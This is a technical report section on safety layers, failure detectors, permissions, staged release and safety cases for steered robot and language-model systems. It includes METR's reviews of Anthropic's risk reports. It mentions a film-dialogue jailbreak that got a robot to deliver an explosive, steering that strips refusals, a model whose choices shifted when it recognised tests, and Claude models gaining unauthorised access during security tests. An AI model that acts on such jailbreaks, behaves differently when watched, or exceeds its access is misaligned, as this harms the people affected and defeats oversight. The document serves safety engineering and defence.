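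The margin should also allow for the decision module's slowest response. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex to protect a mobile robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds, about 150 times as long, in the worst case. Both are short compared with the 0.1 seconds in the example.

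A rescue in May 2016 illustrates why the layer does not need to identify the cause of a failure. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system would have done the same if the pilot had been distracted or an autopilot had been faulty.

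Stopping is not always a safe fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it may have to circle instead. A gripper that stops while pressing on a hand keeps pressing, so the slow arm's simple controller may also need to back away after contact.

### Detectors that learn to recognize failure

Some failures are hard to define with a formula, such as a robot missing its grasp and carrying on with nothing in its gripper. Detectors for these failures can be trained on examples of them. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network trained on successful and failed runs. At each step, it reads the activations in the last layer of a robot policy, just before the policy turns them into movements, and converts them into a failure score in less than a millisecond.

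The developers tested the detector on a real robot arm using 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They trained it on ten tasks and kept three for testing. On average over several such splits, the detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one 86.8% of the time for the training tasks but only 64.2% of the time for new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

The detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, which *conformal prediction* sets from past results. In a simplified version, engineers record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only in the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at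 most 10%. *SAFE* uses a threshold that changes during the run, but the reasoning is similar.

This guarantee limits only false alarms. To limit missed failures, engineers could calibrate on failed runs instead. Suppose they have 19 failed runs and record the highest score from each. If they set the threshold just below the lowest of these scores, a new failure of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of going undetected, though the alarm might still come too late to help.

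Both guarantees hold only when new runs resemble the calibration runs. The detector in *SAFE*, with its threshold set on familiar tasks, raised more false alarms on new tasks than its guarantee allowed in three of five test settings. An untrained behaviour is likely to cause the same problem even if nobody has altered the network.

Steering can also make a failure detector less reliable, because it changes the activations that the detector reads. Suppose a detector calculates its score as v·h + b, where h is the list of activations. Steering that adds αd to h changes every score by α(v·d). If the threshold is 5 and a typical failing run scores 6 without steering, then steering that lowers every score by 2 makes the detector miss the failure. If steering raises the scores instead, the detector may stop good runs. In a real network the change would vary from step to step, which makes it harder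 to correct.

Slowness could also cause false alarms, as it would with the ten-second watchdog. One version of the detector adds up its scores over the run, and in the developers' examples the total stops rising once the robot has finished. A slow arm adds to its total for longer and may cross the threshold while working as intended.

A detector can also rank danger well but warn too often. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple detector on OpenVLA's activations from runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Within failed runs, it ranked a step close to failure above an earlier one 97.2% of the time. That figure fell to 68.9% when the image was shifted instead of covered. On unaltered images, the detector gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run, though warnings were active in only 2.6%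 of steps. The 97.2% is probably too high, because the training and test runs began from the same simulated states.

The owner of the slow arm would need new successful and failed runs of the steered arm to calibrate such a detector. Monitors that measure speed, position and force directly avoid this problem. Safety layers can also either depend on the policy or work independently of it. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's own attention, the part of the network that selects relevant inputs, so changing the policy may affect the layer too.

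### Safety inside or outside the model

Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's safety should depend on separate components. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to be safe is not enough, because nothing then stops a mistaken decision from reaching the motors. Training data also contain few catastrophic failures to learn from. Kim, Chen and colleagues propose one gate that screens plans and another that corrects movements. The model should be unable to bypass either gate, and neither gate should share the model's parameters or training objectives.

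Many harms break no geometric limit. A robot can hand hot coffee to a child with the same gentle movement it would use for an adult. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives a similar example of pouring boiling water, where the motion is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, add the example of giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, and argue that nobody could list every rule needed to prevent such harms. They want developers to build safety into a robot's data, training and design from the start, with guardrails as a final, complementary layer.

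Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, also emphasize that danger depends on context, but call for several layers of protection. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists three: explicit rules for the model, checks at several stages, and training data about safety. It also gives a reason not to rely on the model alone: in one case, instructions disguised as film dialogue got a model controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails.

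Few of these researchers would leave out either kind of protection. Separate components, such as a gate, are particularly useful for an untrained behaviour because they still work if the alteration has damaged whatever safety the model had learned. Such damage can happen easily in some language models, where even steering in a random direction was enough to make them comply with harmful requests.

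A gate that recognizes the danger of giving coffee to a child needs knowledge about coffee and children, so it will probably be another large model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such models often share training data and may therefore make the same mistakes. If the policy and the gate each miss 1 hazard in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 in 10,000. That rises to 1 in 200 if the gate misses half of the hazards that the policy misses.

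Some systems turn the meaning of a scene into spatial limits on a robot's movement. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model first rejects tasks that could cause irreversible harm. For other tasks, the model names pairs of objects that should not come together, and the system turns these pairs into regions that the robot's arm must avoid. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers rules from camera images and enforces them on the robot's movements.

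Kim and colleagues describe how this could help when a child walks into the path of a robot carrying a hot pan. A crude rule might stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. If the monitor instead widens the region around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, the robot can slow down and put the pan somewhere else. The movement layer can enforce that region reliably, but only after the monitor has detected the child and identified the pan as hot.

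Good performance on tests of physical common sense would not prove that a system will always show it. Until there is better evidence, the owner can exclude situations that depend on it, such as those involving hot coffee or children, from the operating domain. The slow arm's domain already excludes both because it allows only a fixed list of toys and one trained adult.

### Permissions and reversible actions for language models

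Language models rarely have an outer limit like the one on the slow arm. Engineers can write down which positions of an arm are dangerous and measure how close it is to them, but they have no such measurement for text. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else. Refusing to answer is the nearest equivalent to braking, but it is not always safe, for instance when a worker asks how to shut down a leaking machine.

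Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that existing guardrails for foundation models mostly reduce risk in practice without guaranteeing any limit on behaviour. They also point out that most guardrails check one output at a time, but harm in areas such as mental health often builds up over a conversation.

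Developers can set a firm limit at the point where a model's text is turned into action. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a drink-pouring robot whose language model cannot command the motors and can only fill in a request of a fixed type. Other software checks the request, plans the movement and carries it out if the arm can reach without a collision. This prevents the model from making the robot perform a new kind of movement, though it can still choose the wrong cup.

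Restricting permissions limits the harm that a model working with software can do. An agent that answers questions about a company's accounts can have permission to read them but not to make payments. The computer system has to enforce these permissions, because steering, a weight edit or a new prompt could lead the model to ignore a rule that exists only in its instructions. Limits also need to cover totals, since a cap of $50 per payment still allows a loss of $50,000 over 1,000 payments.

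If an agent has to make changes, its owner can restrict it to reversible ones, such as moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or editing a copy of a database. The possible damage then depends on how quickly somebody notices a mistake. An agent that changes 200 records an hour could spoil 4,800 before a daily check. Restoring the records is easy, but it does not undo decisions people have already based on them.

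Restricting permissions does little to limit harm from a model that only gives advice. If the edited model approves a lift of 4.5 tonnes on the crane that can now carry only 4, no restriction on its software access will prevent the accident, but an overload cut-out set to the crane's new limit would. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, the owner can have the agent prepare a draft and a person send it.

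## Building the argument for deployment

The owner of the slow arm may now have trial results, side-effect tests and a tested safety layer, but somebody still has to explain why they add up to permission to work beside a person. That explanation is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

- *Objectives* are what has to be true for the system to be safe enough, such as a limit on the rate of injuries.
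- *Arguments* explain why the system meets the objectives, usually by breaking one large claim into smaller ones.
- *Evidence* is the tests, analyses and records that support the smallest claims.
- *Scope* is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A list of completed tests is not a safety case, because it does not explain why those tests are enough.

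Safety cases began in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. Britain, for instance, began requiring a safety case for every offshore oil and gas installation after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

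Buhl and colleagues sketched what a case for a *frontier* AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models, might contain. Their illustrative objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million per year. No number of trials could establish that, so they argue that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm. They leave a margin for later improvements and require a new case once further training uses more than about 10% of the original compute. Steering would never trigger that requirement, although they also allow for a year's improvement in prompting and surrounding software.

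In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) began a programme of partial safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe AISI's recommended process in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* One person writes the case, a red team tries to break it, and a decision-maker sees it only if the red team approves. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct case for a frontier model.

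Developers have started to publish something similar. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a trial version, released with one internal review and one from METR, an independent evaluator. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organized its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, with subclaims and a list of limitations. But AI companies generally do not make structured, standardized claims that outsiders can check, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

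### A case for the slow arm

The top claim, which comes from the behaviour statement, is that at most 1 carry in 100,000 leads to an unacceptable outcome when one trained adult is at the bench and only the listed toys and instructions are used. An unacceptable outcome is contact above a stated force, movement outside the marked area, or movement after a stop command. Two branches of the argument support the claim.

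**Steering branch: the steering reliably slows the arm, so it doesn't hurt anyone.**

- The chosen neurons cause the slowness. The evidence is the comparison with random groups of neurons.
- The effect holds throughout the operating domain. The evidence is new trials on the real arm.
- The steering does not make the arm dangerous in some other way. The evidence is the side-effect battery.

**Limiter branch: whatever the policy commands, a separate controller prevents harm.**

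- The controller holds the gripper at or below 0.25 metres per second. The evidence is an analysis of its code and tests with deliberately dangerous commands.
- At that speed, contact stays below the stated force even in the worst position, and the arm backs away afterwards. The evidence is measurements on a dummy hand.
- The controller also enforces the marked area and the stop command. The evidence is further tests with dangerous commands.
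- The steering code cannot change or delay the controller. The evidence is an inspection of the wiring and software.

The next step is to look for defeaters, the specific reasons why a claim might be false or might not support the claim above it.

| Branch | Defeater | Answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A hand in the camera image changes how the policy moves | Trials with a dummy hand | Real hands move less predictably |
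| Steering | The arm speeds up in a state that no trial reached | More trials | States too rare to appear in them |
| Steering | The steering code crashes and full speed returns | A separate component that stops the arm | This answer belongs to the limiter branch |
| Steering | An update gives the neurons another meaning | Repeat the search and the trials | The evidence expires with every update |
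| Limiter | The controller limits each joint's speed, not the gripper's | Calculate the gripper's speed from all the joints | Small measurement errors, covered by a margin |
| Limiter | The gripper slowly presses a hand against the bench | Force sensors that make the arm back away | Sensor failure, so fit two |
| Limiter | A toy falls on a hand | Allow only light, soft toys | Someone uses an unlisted toy |
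| Limiter | Someone raises the limit | Lock the setting and log any change | Deliberate tampering |

The joint-speed defeater is easy to overlook. A joint turning at 0.5 radians per second moves a gripper 0.4 metres away at 0.2 metres per second, which is within the limit. With the arm stretched to 0.8 metres, the same joint speed moves the gripper at 0.4 metres per second, which exceeds it. Falling toys need a separate argument because the controller has no effect on them. A toy dropped from 40 centimetres lands at 2.8 metres per second, about 11 times the limit.

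The reviewer can find out which branch the case depends on by deleting each in turn. Without the limiter branch, the steering alone has to meet the limit of 1 in 100,000, and by the earlier calculation, showing that it does takes about three years of trials at a single steering strength.

Without the steering branch, the reviewer can assume the worst case, in which the policy gives dangerous commands on every carry. The controller then has to prevent harm in all but 1 carry in 100,000. Engineers can test it with 300,000 runs of dangerous commands, each lasting 20 seconds, with nobody in reach and no toys to put back. This would take about ten continuous weeks on one arm, or one week on ten arms. The result is only as good as the choice of commands, but a speed limiter is also simple enough for engineers to prove that no command gets past its limit, which they cannot do for a network with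 billions of parameters. The evidence also remains valid if they change the steering or replace the policy.

The eight-day test plan described earlier is quicker, but it gives the wrong answer if the policy and the controller tend to fail together. A safety case that doesn't rely on the steering avoids this problem.

The steering branch still matters for usefulness. If the steering fails, the controller will keep cutting the policy's commands, and the arm may deliver late or miss the toy. The steering therefore has to support the claim of at most 1 late delivery in 100. If the unsteered arm does equally well with the same controller, there is no reason to approve the steering.

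### A steered language model

Suppose a pharmacy has steered its chatbot to refuse fewer harmless questions about medicines. The top claim is that the chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice in at most 1 conversation in 100,000.

The steering branch rests on the claim that the chatbot still refuses what it should. Goyal and Daumé found that steering of this kind weakens a model's refusals under attack, which is a serious defeater for that claim. A defeater like this would not matter much for the arm, because the limiter branch could support the case on its own.

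A similar branch for the chatbot would fail if it relied on a filter that reads every answer and blocks dangerous ones. The arm's controller compares a measured speed with a fixed limit, but no such limit separates safe advice about doses from dangerous advice, especially when the filter does not know who is asking. Some users will also reword their questions until a dangerous answer gets through, so the filter's success rate on past questions doesn't limit its failure rate on new ones.

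Automated testing cannot fill the gap. The pharmacy could run 300,000 simulated conversations and have another model judge the answers. If the judge flagged none of them but misses half of all dangerous answers, the result would support an upper limit of only 1 in 50,000 on the rate of dangerous answers, and only for conversations like the simulated ones.

The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The problem has since grown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own analysis, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaves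 better or worse as a result. A small chatbot may be much less aware of tests, but its owner would have to check.

Frontier developers can sometimes argue instead that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. That argument may work for weapon design, but it cannot work for the pharmacy, because giving someone the wrong dose takes no special ability.

The owner can fix the case by changing the system. If the model can only choose passages from approved leaflets, which ordinary software then displays, it can no longer invent a dose. It could still choose the wrong leaflet, so the case would need a claim about that error, which is much easier to define and count. Otherwise, the owner could let only pharmacists use the chatbot and have them check each dose, or refuse the deployment.

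### Guidance that assumes training data

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example follows the same approach. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product and was written mainly for self-driving vehicles. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but does not prescribe particular tests.

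| | AMLAS | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One learned component | The whole product |
| What it assumes about training data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to express the safety requirements | The developer can argue that the data suit the intended use |
| What is left when the behaviour has none | Safety requirements, independent verification and checks after integration | Hazard analysis, separate protective functions, independent assessment and monitoring in use |

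AMLAS has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The argument links the requirements to the trained model through the data. The slow arm lacks that link, because nobody collected data to express the requirement "carry slowly near a person" and training never optimized for it. The examples used to find a steering direction are no substitute for that data. They determine only the direction, not how the arm behaves when engineers apply it, and Häon and colleagues' method needs no examples.

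The verification stage remains useful, but the argument for deployment depends on it much more when the behaviour was never trained. In ordinary machine learning, good test results confirm what the developer already had reason to expect from the data. For an untrained behaviour, the test results are nearly all the evidence there is, so gaps in them matter more.

UL 4600 is less affected, because a safety case for a whole product can rely on a component that wasn't trained. The limiter branch fits UL 4600 well for this reason. But this helps only if such a component exists, and the pharmacy's original design has none. For a composition, both guides can cover the data behind each part, but the owner still needs evidence about the states that arise only when the parts work together.

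### Reopening the case when something changes

A *dynamic safety case* links each claim to measurements taken while the system is in use, and reopens the claim when a measurement crosses a set limit or when something the claim depends on changes. UL 4600 calls these measurements *safety performance indicators*. For the slow arm, the links might look like this.

| Claim | Measurement | What reopens it |
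|---|---|---|
| At most 1 delivery in 100 is late | Late deliveries per day | 10 or more in a day |
| The steering slows the arm | How often the controller has to cut a command | Twice the rate in the final trials |
| Evidence about the steering still applies | Version of the weights, steering code and strength | Any difference |
| Contact is harmless | Peak force at each contact | Half the stated limit |
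| The operating domain is right | Toys, instructions and people at the bench | Anything not on the list |

The limits have to balance false alarms against missed problems. At 400 carries a day, an arm that is late 1% of the time averages four late deliveries a day. An alarm set at ten late deliveries a day will sound by chance on roughly one working day in 125. If the true rate rises to 3%, the average becomes 12 a day and the alarm has about a 76% chance of sounding on any given day, so it will probably sound within two days.

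The count of cut commands is especially useful because the owner can use it to detect failing steering while the controller is still protecting the worker, and reopen the steering branch of the argument without waiting for an injury. Some changes, such as an update to the weights, should reopen claims before any measurement changes. If the software records which version of the weights each test used, then when the weights change it can mark every result about the old version as out of date and switch the steering off until engineers have run new tests.

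Measurements can prompt a developer to recheck a safety claim only if it collects the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts requested by METR, its staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR's request, rather than the company's own measurements, thus led Anthropic to recheck its claim. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

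### The objection from confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may notice the evidence in favour and explain away the rest. Buhl and colleagues cite several critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argue that safety cases can create false assurance because they are so hard to write well or review properly.

The standard example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft type had a recent safety case, but a public inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. An owner could easily make the same assumption about a steered arm whose base system has a long, clean record.

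Defenders reply that people who approve systems without a safety case have the same bias, and that a written argument at least gives others something to attack. The work can also be divided so that somebody gains from finding mistakes. AISI, for example, wants cases to include the failed attempts of a red team with a strong incentive to succeed. The owner can add a case against deployment, written by someone other than the first author, and record before the trials which results would lead to refusal. The Nimrod inquiry itself proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" rather than abandoning them, to direct attention to what might go wrong.

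The evidence for either side is thin. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical research on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Many of those practitioners write safety cases for a living, so they are hardly neutral. The replies give convincing reasons to change who writes and reviews a case, but they don't show that review will be good enough, since even the Nimrod case had an independent adviser.

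### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's eight-claim argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

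If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the argument for deployment gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. The developer would then need a new argument before deploying a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reviewer can similarly ask whether any test in a safety case would have given a different result if the claim were false. For example, if a model deliberately made worse still passes a battery of side-effect tests, those tests are poor evidence about the steered model.

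They also found that examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. Anyone approving a system based on a shortened case should therefore ask whether an outsider has read the full one.

The eight claims also depend on each other, so they give much less protection than eight independent claims would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic says many of them would fail if the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, were false. He also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, because it found the incidents in its security tests only by looking back.

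METR's other reviews in 2026 follow a similar pattern:

- In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several subclaims weak. It relied partly on the fact that the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. A new untrained behaviour has no such record.
- METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.
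- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A decision-maker who had asked METR only whether the risk was low would have heard "yes" in March, October and November, and missed most of the flaws in the arguments. Reviewers should give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on each step leading to it.

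These reviews have limits. The October review was fairly light, used only Anthropic's internal report, and let the company veto publication or redact the text, although it did neither. METR had much more access for the November review, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information. The owner of a robot arm is unlikely to attract a reviewer of this kind, but could at least ask an engineer from another company to do the review and agree in writing that the engineer may publish a refusal.

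### Releasing in stages

Even a good case may contain an undetected mistake, so the owner should gradually increase the number of people exposed. The slow arm might go through four stages, again with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | Who is in reach | Length | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dummy hand | 300 carries | Any unacceptable outcome |
| 2 | One engineer, with the limit lowered to 0.1 metres per second | 400 carries | Any contact above half the stated force |
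| 3 | One trained worker at one bench | 8,000 carries, or 20 working days | The same, or 10 late deliveries in a day |
| 4 | One trained worker at each of ten benches | As long as approval lasts | The same at any bench, which stops all ten |

Suppose the case is badly wrong and the arm injures someone in 1 carry in 1,000. If the owner started with ten benches and reviewed the results after 20 working days, the arms would complete 80,000 carries and cause about 80 injuries before the review. With a staged release, the first injury would almost certainly happen before the end of the third stage and would stop the release. The force limit might stop the release earlier, after a contact too gentle to hurt anyone.

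Completing the stages does not prove that the arm meets its strictest limit. If unacceptable outcomes happened in 1 carry in 100,000, we would have only about an 8% chance of seeing one in the third stage, so the claim about rare harm still depends on the limiter branch.

Owners are tempted to relax a stopping rule once it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that the bar for changing rules under pressure should be much higher. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a similar dispute. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's revised safety policy had dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

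The hazards of a robot arm on a bench are much better understood than those of a new model, so there is less excuse for leaving the rule open. Flexibility is reasonable when nobody can foresee what a new model will do. The controller can enforce the stop automatically, and someone who does not benefit from the release should decide when to restart. Any repair to the steering is a new alteration, so it should go back to the first stage.

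Staged deployment also works only if the owner can withdraw the release. A company can switch off steering on its own servers within seconds, but it cannot recall an edited model once people have downloaded the weights. For an open release, all the evidence must therefore be gathered beforehand.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The table below gives the minimum evidence an approver should accept for an untrained behaviour, based on the worst plausible harm and whether it is reversible. Each row adds to the requirements of the rows above. These requirements are this report's proposal, not an established standard.

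| Worst plausible harm | Can it be undone? | Example | Least evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Yes, at once | A toy arrives late | A written behaviour statement and 30 new trials without a serious failure |
| Financial loss | Yes, within a day | An agent spoils records in a database with a backup | 300 new trials without a serious failure, a side-effect battery and a rehearsed way to restore the records |
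| Financial loss | No | An agent sends wrong offers to customers | A person's approval for each irreversible action, or an enforced cap on the total loss |
| Minor injury | Yes, it heals | An arm bruises a hand | A protective limit that holds whatever the model does, staged release and a reviewer from outside the team |
| Permanent injury or death | No | A crane drops its load | A case that holds with no credit for the untrained behaviour, and an outside reviewer who can refuse approval |
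| Many deaths | No | A model helps someone make a weapon | Strong evidence that the system cannot contribute to the harm, or several independent barriers that each prevent it; otherwise refusal |

The biggest step is between financial loss and injury. Thirty or 300 trials can support claims about failures in a few per cent of uses, which may be tolerable when the result is a toy arriving late, but not claims about the much lower rates that people expect for injuries. From the injury row onwards, the main evidence therefore has to come from something other than the behaviour itself.

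A system's row in the table depends on its use as much as on how it was altered. The slow arm belongs in the minor injury row while it carries soft toys, but it would move down a row if it carried knives. The edited model that gives advice about crane loads belongs in the row for permanent injury or death, so it needs the overload cut-out. The pharmacy's original chatbot also belongs in that row and would not pass.

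The table leaves out benefits. If pharmacy customers currently get their advice from worse sources, refusing the chatbot might harm more people than approving it. An approver could then reasonably accept weaker evidence, but only if somebody has measured how often people come to harm without the system. The owner also has to show that no safer design, such as the one limited to approved leaflets, would provide most of the same benefit.
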